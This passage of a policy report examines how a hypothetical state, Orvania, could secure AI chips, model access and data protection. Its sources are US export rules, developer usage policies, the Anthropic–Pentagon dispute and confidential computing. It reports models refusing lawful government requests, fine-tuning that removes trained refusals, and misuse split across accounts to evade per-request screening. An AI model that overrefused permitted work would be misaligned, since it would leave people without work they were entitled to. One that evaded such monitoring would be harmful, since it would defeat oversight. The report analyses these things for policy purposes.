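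In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made it easier to sell certain chips to China and Macau. The bureau would now judge license applications case by case instead of normally refusing them. One condition, set out in the Federal Register, limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive.

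Sales like these can delay other buyers' orders. IFP, an American think tank, calculates that making 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips for China could delay about 75,000 of its newer B200s, because both use the same kind of memory. This is an upper estimate, because it assumes that memory makers can't increase supply at all. Unless the guarantee includes a delivery date, Orvania could have a valid licence and a signed contract and still wait an extra year for its chips.

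US export policy towards the United Arab Emirates loosened and then tightened within a few months. *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026) reported in July that the Emirati government would be able to obtain AI chips without a licence. In November, BIS introduced a licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved organisations. The exception may cover many of the buyers who benefited in July, but anyone else has to apply for a licence.

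That requirement was part of a much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. About 40 countries already needed licences for advanced chips, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because BIS considered them likely places for smugglers to divert chips. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials. The rule also removed the framework's restriction on closed weights.

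In the five new countries, American companies can still receive chips without a licence if the exporter files reports. If Orvania joined the list, its national laboratory would need a licence for chips that an American cloud company could install in the country without one.

The same rule covers chips that are already installed. A data centre anywhere in the world needs a US licence if it provides more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or another embargoed country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that this applies even if the data centre takes on such customers long after it bought the chips. Orvania would therefore need a US licence to rent most of its domestic cluster to a Chinese developer. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence.

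WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had told companies that selling computing capacity was outside its rules. Orvania could buy chips after careful legal advice and later find that the law on using them had changed. Even if Orvania's courts did not recognise the American rule, the country would still need American approval for its next shipment.

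### Chips at home and hours abroad

If the supply of new chips stopped, Orvania's existing ones would keep working, but they would make up a shrinking share of what a frontier developer has:

> share left = 1 ÷ (yearly growth of frontier capacity)ʸᵉᵃʳˢ

The Diffusion Framework's allowance for approved companies from the middle group rose from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027, slightly more than doubling each year. Abecassis and colleagues' projection for the cost of the leading cluster implies 1.9-fold annual growth. Capacity should grow faster than cost because chips become cheaper for the same performance. It would triple each year if each dollar also bought almost 60% more computing every year.

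| Years without new chips | Share left if frontier capacity doubles yearly | Share left if it triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 25% | 11% |
| 4 | 6% | 1% |

Ageing matters much more than breakdowns. If 5% of the chips also failed each year and Orvania had no spares, the 6% would fall only to 5%.

These figures overstate the harm to public services. After four years, the surviving chips could still run a model about as fast as on the day they arrived, and a better small model might give better answers. The decline would hurt Orvania's researchers most, because they would fall further behind anyone training new models. A cap on chip holdings could slow the decline, but a cap on training runs alone would not.

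With cloud hours, Orvania could lose all its compute on the first day of a cutoff, and perhaps its stored data and half-finished training runs too. It should keep copies of its weights at home, which costs little, and test whether a second operator can run them. While the service lasts, cloud hours do have an advantage over chips, because the operator can replace old hardware and Orvania could negotiate for hours on each new generation.

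A foreign-owned data centre inside Orvania falls somewhere in between. If the owner shut it down, the government could seize the building, but it would need the passwords and people who could run the machines. The government would also be unlikely to receive another shipment of hardware.

### Attacks, location checks and remote switches

Owning chips exposes a state to physical threats that it would avoid by renting abroad. Orvania's 1,000 chips would probably share one building and one electrical substation, so a fire, a saboteur or a missile could stop all of them. Splitting the chips equally between two sites would let half the service survive the loss of one, but if the connection between the sites were slow, a training run would have to use a single site and would take about twice as long. Under the MIRI draft's registration rules, other governments would also know where the cluster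 was. If Orvania has a hostile neighbour, renting some cloud hours in a distant country would be a sensible backup.

Features built into the chips could weaken the advantage of whoever holds them. A location check sends a signal from a server at a known place and times the chip's reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips.

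A check like this only shows where a chip is. Remote disabling goes further, and Sastry and colleagues discuss it as one way to enforce rules on compute. A chip could be designed to shut down on command, or to need a digital permit that expires every few months. Disconnecting the chip from the internet might block a command, but it wouldn't keep a permit from expiring. With such permits, Orvania's chips could stop working almost as suddenly as a hosted model, even though Orvania owned them.

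Both sides could want remote disabling, because the other parties could give Orvania more chips if they knew they could stop a forbidden training run. But a criminal who stole the key that signs the permits could threaten every hospital that used the chips. Sastry and colleagues also discuss controls that several parties operate together, and Orvania could insist on being one of those parties. It should at least ask for a written list of every remote function in the hardware and software, and have its own engineers disconnect a server for a month to see whether it keeps working.

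### Leverage that grows with time

Refusing to sell chips works much more slowly than cutting off a hosted model. Orvania would have time to negotiate, ration its capacity or look for another supplier, provided that nobody could remotely disable the chips it already had. But the pressure would also take longer to remove, because even after a settlement Orvania would have to wait for factories to fill its order.

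The other supplier would probably be Chinese. Goujon and colleagues infer that one aim of the Diffusion Framework was to make other countries depend on American infrastructure before China had enough chips to offer an alternative. They cite reports that the Chinese factory making Huawei's AI chips had raised the usable share of its output from 20% to 40% in a year. At the time, those chips still relied on imported Korean memory, which the United States had restricted in December 2024, so it would still have had some control over Orvania's supply if Orvania had bought from Huawei.

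The supplier's leverage is weakest just after a delivery and strongest when the chips need replacing. If Orvania takes all 1,000 chips at once, it gets several years of relative freedom and then has to replace the whole cluster. If it takes 200 a year, its cluster will never be entirely out of date, but the supplier can make new demands every year. Orvania could reduce this problem by ordering each batch two years early, so that its existing chips would still be useful if the supplier refused.

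## Whose rules govern use of the model

Even if Orvania keeps its access, a model may refuse to do something that Orvanian law allows. Large developers have usage policies that set out what customers may do with their models. Orvania's parliament has no vote on these policies, yet they could determine how the country's police, army and hospitals use AI.

### How a company's policy becomes a rule

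A usage policy usually binds the customer by contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for example, include the company's usage policy, so anyone who uses the service agrees to both.

The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests. This can block a user whose contract allows the work, because the model can't reliably check a warrant or a doctor's licence. The developer may also run software that looks for forbidden uses, and it can act against customers it catches. The policy Anthropic brought in on 12 November 2026 lets it warn a customer, slow or limit the service, or end it, according to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI lets customers appeal, but it handles the appeals itself.

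A large customer can sometimes remove some of these controls. Claude Gov is Anthropic's version of Claude for US national security agencies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that its monitoring software can't block anything and only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. Anthropic also can't read the Pentagon's prompts or shut the model down, so it has no technical means of enforcing the usage policy there. If Orvania negotiates its own version of a model, it should ask about the contract, the training and the monitoring separately, because a generous contract won't help much if the model still refuses.

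Policies can also change quickly. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* required the company's approval for national security and intelligence work, and the 2026 version added law enforcement. OpenAI announced the change on 21 October and brought it into force on 20 November, which gave a foreign police force already using the models 30 days to get an American company's approval.

### Three developers' rules

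The table compares OpenAI's new policy with the rules of Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Anthropic column also draws on an August 2025 update in which Anthropic restated its limits on police use. The DeepSeek column describes the October 2023 licence that came with the first version of its V3 model.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | Needs approval; no predicting crime from profiling alone | No tracking, profiling or biometric monitoring; some office and analytical work allowed | No specific clause |
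| Surveillance | No facial recognition databases without consent; no live biometric identification in public | No covert tracking of people by AI agents | No spreading of personal data without authorisation |
| Military use | No weapons development, procurement or use; other national security work needs approval | No weapons development; a separate policy for the Pentagon | Forbidden |
| Elections and politics | No campaigning, lobbying or election interference | No deceiving or targeting voters | No specific clause |
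| Excluded countries | Several, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | The same four and others, plus companies they control | None named |
| Exceptions for governments | Case by case, for a named partner and use | Negotiated with US agencies | None in the licence |

These rules could stop a lot of ordinary government work. OpenAI's ban on weapons "procurement" might prevent a defence ministry from using the model to draft a tender for rifles. Anthropic says its agents must not, for example, track someone's movements without notice or consent, which Orvanian police do when they have a judge's warrant. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* cover mass messaging for or against a ballot measure, so a government could probably use the model to explain a referendum but not to argue for a yes vote. OpenAI also requires human review of high-stakes actions in medicine, migration and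 essential public services. Even if Orvania legalised fully automatic benefit decisions, its welfare office couldn't make them with an OpenAI model.

ConductAtlas adds that local law overrides Anthropic's policy where the two conflict. Orvania's lawyers should read that clause closely, because such a clause may be meant to add duties from local law, not to lift the company's own bans.

DeepSeek's 2023 licence forbade military use "in any way", but the company released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which has no list of forbidden uses. Its models are also subject to Chinese regulations, which since August 2023 have required generative AI services for the public in China to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. Under a Chinese technical standard of February 2024, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions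 chosen for refusal. The regulations don't apply to services offered only abroad. But if a developer sells the same model everywhere, it will refuse the same questions abroad, and an Orvanian pupil who asks about the Tiananmen Square protests may get no answer.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for the department already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision.

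That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in surveillance. The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. If that is accurate, it is a serious practical objection, since an army can't wait for a supplier to answer.

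On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, or he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the model without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with the company. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws.

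OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. The company listed three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The Pentagon had therefore accepted limits that sounded much like those it had rejected from Anthropic. The details may have differed, and Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater".

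Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with opposite results so far.

- **California.** On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, had denied it a fair process and had misused the supply chain law. By then the government had given up its claim that Anthropic could interfere with models already in military use. The court added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.
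- **Washington.** The federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge wrote that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law meant, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

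On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings before. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies can still use it.

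The Pentagon had a large budget, rival suppliers and the power to punish Anthropic, and it still didn't get the terms it wanted. Orvania would have far less bargaining power. In that dispute, Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of *Americans*, but its policy let the Pentagon analyse foreign intelligence, which could include Orvanians' messages.

Orvania's own defence ministry might find the appeals court's reasoning useful. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges relied on Anthropic's control over training and future updates, and on cases where the model had refused government requests. Any foreign model carries the same risks, which Orvania could reduce by insisting on the right to keep a tested version until it has finished testing the next one.

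### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025, the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. A review the company published that May had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken those terms.

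Microsoft hired outside lawyers to review the matter again. On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the use of AI services and of cloud storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. Smith said the company had relied on its own business records and not looked at the customer's data. Its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

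This is probably the best example of a private rule restraining a government. The people under surveillance had no vote in Israel, so they had little reason to expect its parliament to protect them. But Microsoft acted only after journalists uncovered the facts, and the Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. A single company's rule can make abuse harder, but it can do little more if a competitor will take the customer.

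### Exclusion by ownership

Anthropic announced on 5 September 2025 that it would no longer serve companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it doesn't sell, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that they could use its models to help China's military or distill them into competing models. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

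Companies could easily avoid earlier restrictions by country through a foreign subsidiary. The rule closes that loophole, but it is blunt. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of Orvania's largest port. The port obeys Orvanian law and employs Orvanians, but it can't use Claude to schedule ships. If the Chinese company reduced its stake to 49%, the ownership test would no longer exclude the port, although little else about the port would have changed. A guarantee to "the state of Orvania" might not help the port in either case, so the text should specify whether it covers companies that operate there.

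### A lawful request that the model refuses

During a flu outbreak, Orvania's health ministry asks a licensed model which mutations might help the new strain escape the current vaccine. The ministry needs the answer to choose the next vaccine, and the request is legal. The same answer could help someone design a more dangerous virus, so the model refuses.

**With API access**, the ministry depends on the developer. If the model refuses a request, the ministry can reword it, try another licensed model or apply for an exception. Anthropic has a verification programme for life scientists whose work its safeguards would otherwise block. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix this, and the California court found no sign that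 the agency was unhappy with the result. A health ministry in a small foreign country might wait longer for a fix.

**With held weights**, the ministry no longer faces filters that run on the developer's servers, but the model keeps its trained refusals, which the ministry's engineers could change by fine-tuning. The American company Perplexity did this to DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025 so that it would answer questions on about 300 topics that China censors. The computing is cheap, as Singapore's fine-tuning runs show, but the altered model would answer a malicious employee as readily as a virologist, so the ministry would have to control who could use it.

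**With its own model**, Orvania would choose the refusals from the start, but the answers might be worse. Suppose the ministry has 400 questions a week. The licensed model refuses 60 and answers 90% of the rest correctly, while the national model answers all 400 and gets 60% right:

| What the ministry uses | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Licensed model only | 306 |
| National model only | 240 |
| Licensed model, with the national model for refused questions | 342 |

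Using both gives the most correct answers, although the ministry would need experts to find the wrong ones. The numbers are invented, and a small national model might do much worse on difficult biology.

### A short list of forbidden uses

Defenders of private rules can point to Microsoft, and to OpenAI's ban on predicting crime from profiling, which would bind a police force even if its parliament allowed the practice. The agreement also needs developers to stop people from using their models to make biological weapons, and usage policies and refusals are the obvious way to do that.

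The opposing argument is about who has the right to decide. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute objects to a supplier keeping "a private veto over lawful operations" and wants officials accountable to the American people to set the terms of war. If that argument is good for Americans, it is at least as good for Orvanians, who elect neither the company's directors nor the government that regulates them. OpenAI accepts part of the argument, writing that the democratic process, by which it presumably means American democracy, should settle many of the most consequential questions about government use of AI.

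Orvania could ask for the Pentagon's formula and demand every use that is lawful in Orvania. The weakness is that an abusive government can make its abuses lawful. A middle course would be for the agreement to forbid a few uses everywhere and leave the rest to the law of the state using the model:

- making biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons
- breaking into other people's computer systems
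- producing sexual images of children
- training a model above the cap, or using a licensed model's answers to get around it
- mass surveillance of people whom nobody suspects of a crime

The cases above show where this would work and where it would need more.

The list would permit the health ministry's vaccine research. But a filter can't detect a user's purpose, so the developer would probably keep blocking questions about dangerous mutations. The agreement would also need to require developers to verify official laboratories and unblock their work by a deadline.

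The list does not mention autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon would have won that part of its dispute. Adding them might keep the major military powers from signing, and some would also want an exception for offensive cyber operations. It may be simplest to leave military use out of the guarantee and let armies negotiate their own contracts. Orvania's army could then use open-weight models if it found no willing supplier.

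The ban on mass surveillance would probably have covered Israel's Unit 8200 if the ban protected foreigners as well as citizens. Israel might have replied that the people it recorded were under suspicion. If the developer settled that dispute, its private policy would in effect govern use of the model again, so someone independent should make the final decision. The developer could suspend the disputed use immediately, but would have to restore it if the decision went against the developer.

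A list of uses would not help the port, because Anthropic objects to the port's owner. Orvania would need a separate clause covering every company that operates there legally, with exclusions only where the developer has evidence of misuse. Developers worried about distillation would resist this but might accept a narrower promise covering public services, whoever owns them.

For civilian services, a short list of prohibited uses seems better for Orvania than either a company's full policy or a right to every lawful use. But people living under a dictatorship that signed the same agreement would be worse off than under the full policy, because they would lose protections such as OpenAI's ban on social scoring. Adding those protections to the list would help them, but each addition would take a decision away from Orvania's parliament.

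## Protecting government and citizen data

Much of the work a government would give a model involves personal records. If Orvania's ministries use a licensed developer's model, those records will probably leave the country. Before that happens, the government should know where along the route someone can read them, who may keep a copy, and which courts can demand it.

### One taxpayer's file

A tax official wants to know whether a dentist can deduct the cost of turning her garage into a surgery. He pastes her file, including her name, income and medical expenses, into a request and sends it to a model in a foreign data centre.

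| Stage | Can anyone read the file? | Who may keep it | Whose courts can demand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's computers | Yes | The ministry | Orvania's |
| Journey there and back | No, but the time, size and destination are visible | Anyone on the route can record the scrambled traffic | Those of the countries it crosses |
| Entry to the service | Yes, briefly | The developer or its contractor | Those of the host country and of each company's home country |
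| The model's chips | Yes, in an ordinary data centre | Usually nobody, apart from a temporary cache | The same |
| Safety logs | Yes, unless only the customer has the keys | The developer, often for 30 days | The same |
| Web search, if the model uses it | Yes, whatever the model types in | The search company | Those with power over that company |

Encryption in transit protects the file on both journeys. The ministry's software scrambles the request with a key shared only with the receiving service. The service then has to unscramble the request, because an ordinary model can't process encrypted text. OpenAI uses a contractor, Cloudflare, to do this for its American and European addresses. The servers may also store an encrypted copy of part of the processed request for up to 24 hours, to avoid processing the same text twice.

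The ministry can remove the dentist's name, address and tax number before sending the request, and put them back when the answer arrives. This is cheap and works with any provider. But if she is the only dentist in a small town, the rest of the file may still identify her.

### The law follows the company

In 2013, American investigators demanded e-mails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that a US warrant did not cover data on servers in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed. Congress then changed the law with the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act of 2018. A communications or cloud provider under US jurisdiction must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data. Such providers can include European companies that do business in the United States.

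Investigators still need a warrant or another legal order, and a court can forbid the provider to tell its customer. A provider can object that the order would make it break foreign law, but the Act's own procedure for such objections covers only countries that have a special agreement with the United States, such as Britain and Australia. Without an agreement, Orvania would depend on an American judge choosing to give weight to its laws.

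Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress has to renew periodically, has let US intelligence agencies compel American providers to help collect foreigners' communications without a warrant for each person. Choosing a Chinese developer would not solve the problem, since Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate committee investigating public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without French approval. He said he could not, and added that this had never happened. His testimony shows that a data centre in France and a French subsidiary were not enough for Microsoft to make that promise.

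Private lawsuits can expose data too. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that the New York Times' copyright case forced OpenAI to hand over 20 million user chats. In 2025, the court also ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would normally have deleted. The order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI was not storing their requests.

### Europe's proposed levels of protection

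The European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) gives its two main concerns as Europe's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign providers. The proposal sets four levels of assurance for cloud services, which Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* summarises:

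1. The provider stores and processes data in the EU.
2. It also shows that it is independent of non-EU countries and discloses where its software comes from.
3. EU owners control it, and its staff meet citizenship rules, although the Commission can recognise foreign providers.
4. It has full control over its software supply chain, with no interference from a non-EU country.

A promise to Orvania of "storage in Europe" would match only the first level, which concerns location, and not the third, which concerns control. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the CLOUD Act makes it "difficult to reach" the stricter levels. The Commission estimates that only 1% of public services need the fourth level.

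None of this is law yet. Two members of the European Parliament presented a draft report on 11 November, which is not the Parliament's final position. According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), the two members want common standards and accredited auditors because providers might otherwise choose whichever label is easiest to get. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree, and the target for adoption is late 2027.

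Critics disagree about whether the proposal is too strict or too weak. Some foreign companies call it discriminatory. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) argues that the proposal will probably preserve the status quo, partly because it treats dependence on foreign providers as an information security problem.

### Regions, retention and keys

OpenAI can store customers' content in ten regions but process it locally in only three: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A customer that chooses Japan may therefore have its files stored there but processed elsewhere. Regional service adds 10% to the price of newer models and doesn't cover account details or usage statistics. Orvania is not among the regions, so it would have to choose a foreign country to host its data.

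Under a zero-data-retention contract, the developer deletes each request after answering it, which leaves much less data for a court to demand. But the developer may not offer such a contract for every model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all requests and answers for 30 days to look for misuse. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that this overrode existing zero-retention agreements for those models. A ministry with such an agreement could avoid having its data retained only by staying with an older model.

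Anthropic acknowledged in June that its 30-day retention rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. In August, OpenAI announced that approved business customers could use its most advanced models with zero retention, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two policies. Anthropic opened a public beta of its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 23 November. Competition probably helped customers get better terms, and there would be less competition under a cap with only one or two licensed developers.

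These were the terms at the end of November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models* and the two companies' other documents:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic (Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Keeps requests and answers for up to 30 days | Keeps them for at least 30 days |
| Zero retention | For approved customers | Temporary option for eligible customers, for Fable only and for internal use |
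| Screening across many requests | Private Safety Processing, with storage the customer controls | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with 30 days of logs in the customer's cloud account |
| What the developer learns from an alert | Its category and severity | That there is an alert, without the related data |
| Main exceptions | Can withdraw zero retention for a model, with notice; keeps suspected child abuse images | Can withdraw the temporary option; safety investigations and legal duties can extend retention |

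Zero retention also doesn't cover every feature. OpenAI still stores uploaded files and fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them. Anthropic's new system covers requests sent through its main programming interface but not uploaded files or batches, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). If the tax official uploaded the dentist's file instead of pasting it, different retention rules could apply.

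The next protection is customer-held keys. The customer encrypts its stored logs and can stop others from reading them by withdrawing the key. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's customers will hold the keys, while Anthropic's software, run by the cloud company, occasionally scans the logs for about 15 minutes. The software must be able to read the logs during a scan, so Orvania would still have to trust the cloud company during that time. The cloud companies in the beta are also American. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks, which have strict confidentiality rules but less reason than a foreign ministry to worry about US jurisdiction.

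### Hiding the file from the data centre

Data usually has to be decrypted before a model can process it. In principle, a computer could process encrypted text without decrypting it, but *OpenPcc* (2026) finds that the extra computation has so far made purely cryptographic methods impractical for large language models. Confidential computing is more practical. The chip decrypts the data only inside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the data centre's administrators can't normally see into.

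For the dentist's file, it could work like this:

1. A server starts the model's software inside the protected area, whose memory the processor encrypts.
2. The processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The ministry's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version Orvania's experts have inspected.
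4. The developer makes a similar check before it releases the key to the model's weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes how the server then decrypts the weights only inside the protected memory. The protection has to extend to the graphics chips that do most of the work.
5. The ministry encrypts the file so that only this protected area can open it.
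6. The model answers, and the software encrypts the reply and erases the file.

A developer might also want this because of step 4. The same hardware can hide a citizen's file from the developer and the developer's model weights from whoever runs the servers.

Orvania would still have to trust several parties. An attestation identifies the software but doesn't prove that it is trustworthy, so someone has to read the code again after every update. The chipmaker could leak a signing key or build in a flaw. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which make most of the relevant chips, are all American. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, a physical attack that recovered secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems by attaching a device costing under $1,000 to a server's memory. An attacker with the right key could forge an attestation. The data-centre operator, whom the system is meant to keep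 out, is best placed to attach such a device.

Confidential computing nevertheless makes foreign access much harder. A court that demanded last month's files would get nothing readable, and a secret change to the software should alter its fingerprint.

Apple, Google and Meta already run versions of this for consumer services, but it is only beginning for the most capable models. OpenAI's chief executive announced on 25 November 2026 that a small group of business customers was testing Private Inference, which *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) compares to Apple's system for Siri. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company is adding capacity but has given no date for general release. OpenAI has not published the technical details either, so Orvania's experts could not yet check the design.

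### Who looks for misuse?

The agreement gives licensed developers a reason to read requests, because the other parties will want them to catch people using the models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That aim is reasonable, but it conflicts directly with Orvania's reasonable wish that nobody abroad read its citizens' files.

Checking each request separately and deleting it immediately would satisfy Orvania, but Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that this misses the most sophisticated misuse. An attacker could ask about a hospital's software on Monday, look for a weakness in it on Tuesday, and use a different account to write the attack on Wednesday. Each request might look like ordinary security work. Stolen passwords are also easier to spot when the developer can compare today's activity with last week's. The argument is plausible,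 but Anthropic has not published a measurement of how much more misuse it catches with 30 days of logs.

Automated screening could reduce the conflict. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that looks for patterns in a customer's requests and sends OpenAI only a short signal about the type of risk. If this software ran inside a protected area with attestation, Orvania could check that it looked for weapons and not, say, for the names of opposition politicians.

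Handling alerts is the harder problem. If Orvania sends 100,000 requests a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, there will be 100 false alerts a day. The developer can't read the requests to check the alerts, so Orvanian staff have to do it, and the ministry needs its own records to match the alerts against. When OpenAI restricts an account, the customer can appeal and choose whether to share the relevant content. Under a similar process, Orvania might have to show a foreign company the dentist's file or lose access. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who leads this work, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved challenges.

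A national operator could do the screening instead. An Orvanian agency would run the developer's detection software, read the flagged requests and report confirmed misuse. This would keep foreigners away from the files and work well against criminals and careless employees. It would work badly if Orvania's own government misused the model, since the agency could ignore the alerts. The developer could test the agency by sending it harmless imitations of an attack and counting how many it reported, but the agency might still not report real misuse by Orvania's army.

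Automated screening with Orvanian reviewers seems good enough for a tax office or a school. For models that could help with a biological weapon, the other parties can reasonably insist that someone from outside Orvania read the most serious cases. Orvania could ask that this person be an inspector whom both sides accept, who works in Orvania and sees only the flagged requests.

### Keeping the data at home

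If Orvania runs a model on its own servers, no foreign company has to hold the dentist's file, and a court order to a developer that never received the file couldn't obtain it. This is one of the better arguments for a compute guarantee. It applies even to an open-weight model from abroad, because weights can't send data anywhere by themselves. Engineers should still block outgoing connections from the software that runs the model, since that software could send data out.

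But governments lose data too. In 2015, the US government discovered that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed a storage system that hundreds of thousands of officials used, and there was no full backup. A large cloud company would probably have protected the data better in both cases.

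Orvania should therefore compare real arrangements, including how quickly its staff fix known flaws, who can log in to the servers, and when staff last restored a backup. Its own administrators may be tempted to look up a neighbour or sell a celebrity's file. Confidential computing can also help with this by hiding files from the people who run the national cluster.

### Which data can go where

If Orvania could tolerate a foreign government reading the data, a good contract is probably enough. Otherwise, the data should go only where the provider can't read it.

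| Data | Example | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Public, or harmless if published | Tax guidance | Any licensed model through an API |
| Internal, without personal details or secrets | A draft circular | API with zero retention |
| Records of identifiable people | The dentist's file | Confidential computing, or a well-run national server |
| Anything that could endanger lives or national security | Addresses of protected witnesses | National servers with no internet connection |

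A large collection of data can belong lower in the table than a single record. One tax file belongs in the third row, but the files of all 50 million Orvanians belong in the fourth because they would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

For the third row, Orvania can't yet rely on confidential computing with the most capable models. Until then, the tax office could remove the identifying details and send the question to a licensed model with zero retention, as long as the remaining facts don't identify the person. If they do, as with the only dentist in town, the office could use a weaker model on its own servers. If those servers are badly run, the official should look up the answer himself until somebody fixes them.

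## Arrangements between an API and unrestricted compute

If a licensed developer allowed a copy of its model to be kept in Orvania, the country's tax office would not have to choose between a strong model abroad and a weaker one at home. The developer could run the copy in an Orvanian data centre, deliver the weights inside tamper-resistant hardware, or entrust them to an Orvanian company. Each arrangement would give Orvania something an API does not, but would also give thieves a new target.

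### From least to most control

The table orders eight arrangements roughly by how much control the state gains. The "unrestricted" chips in the last row are still subject to the general cap but face no other limit.

| Arrangement | What the state can newly do | What the developer can still stop | What could leak | What someone must verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
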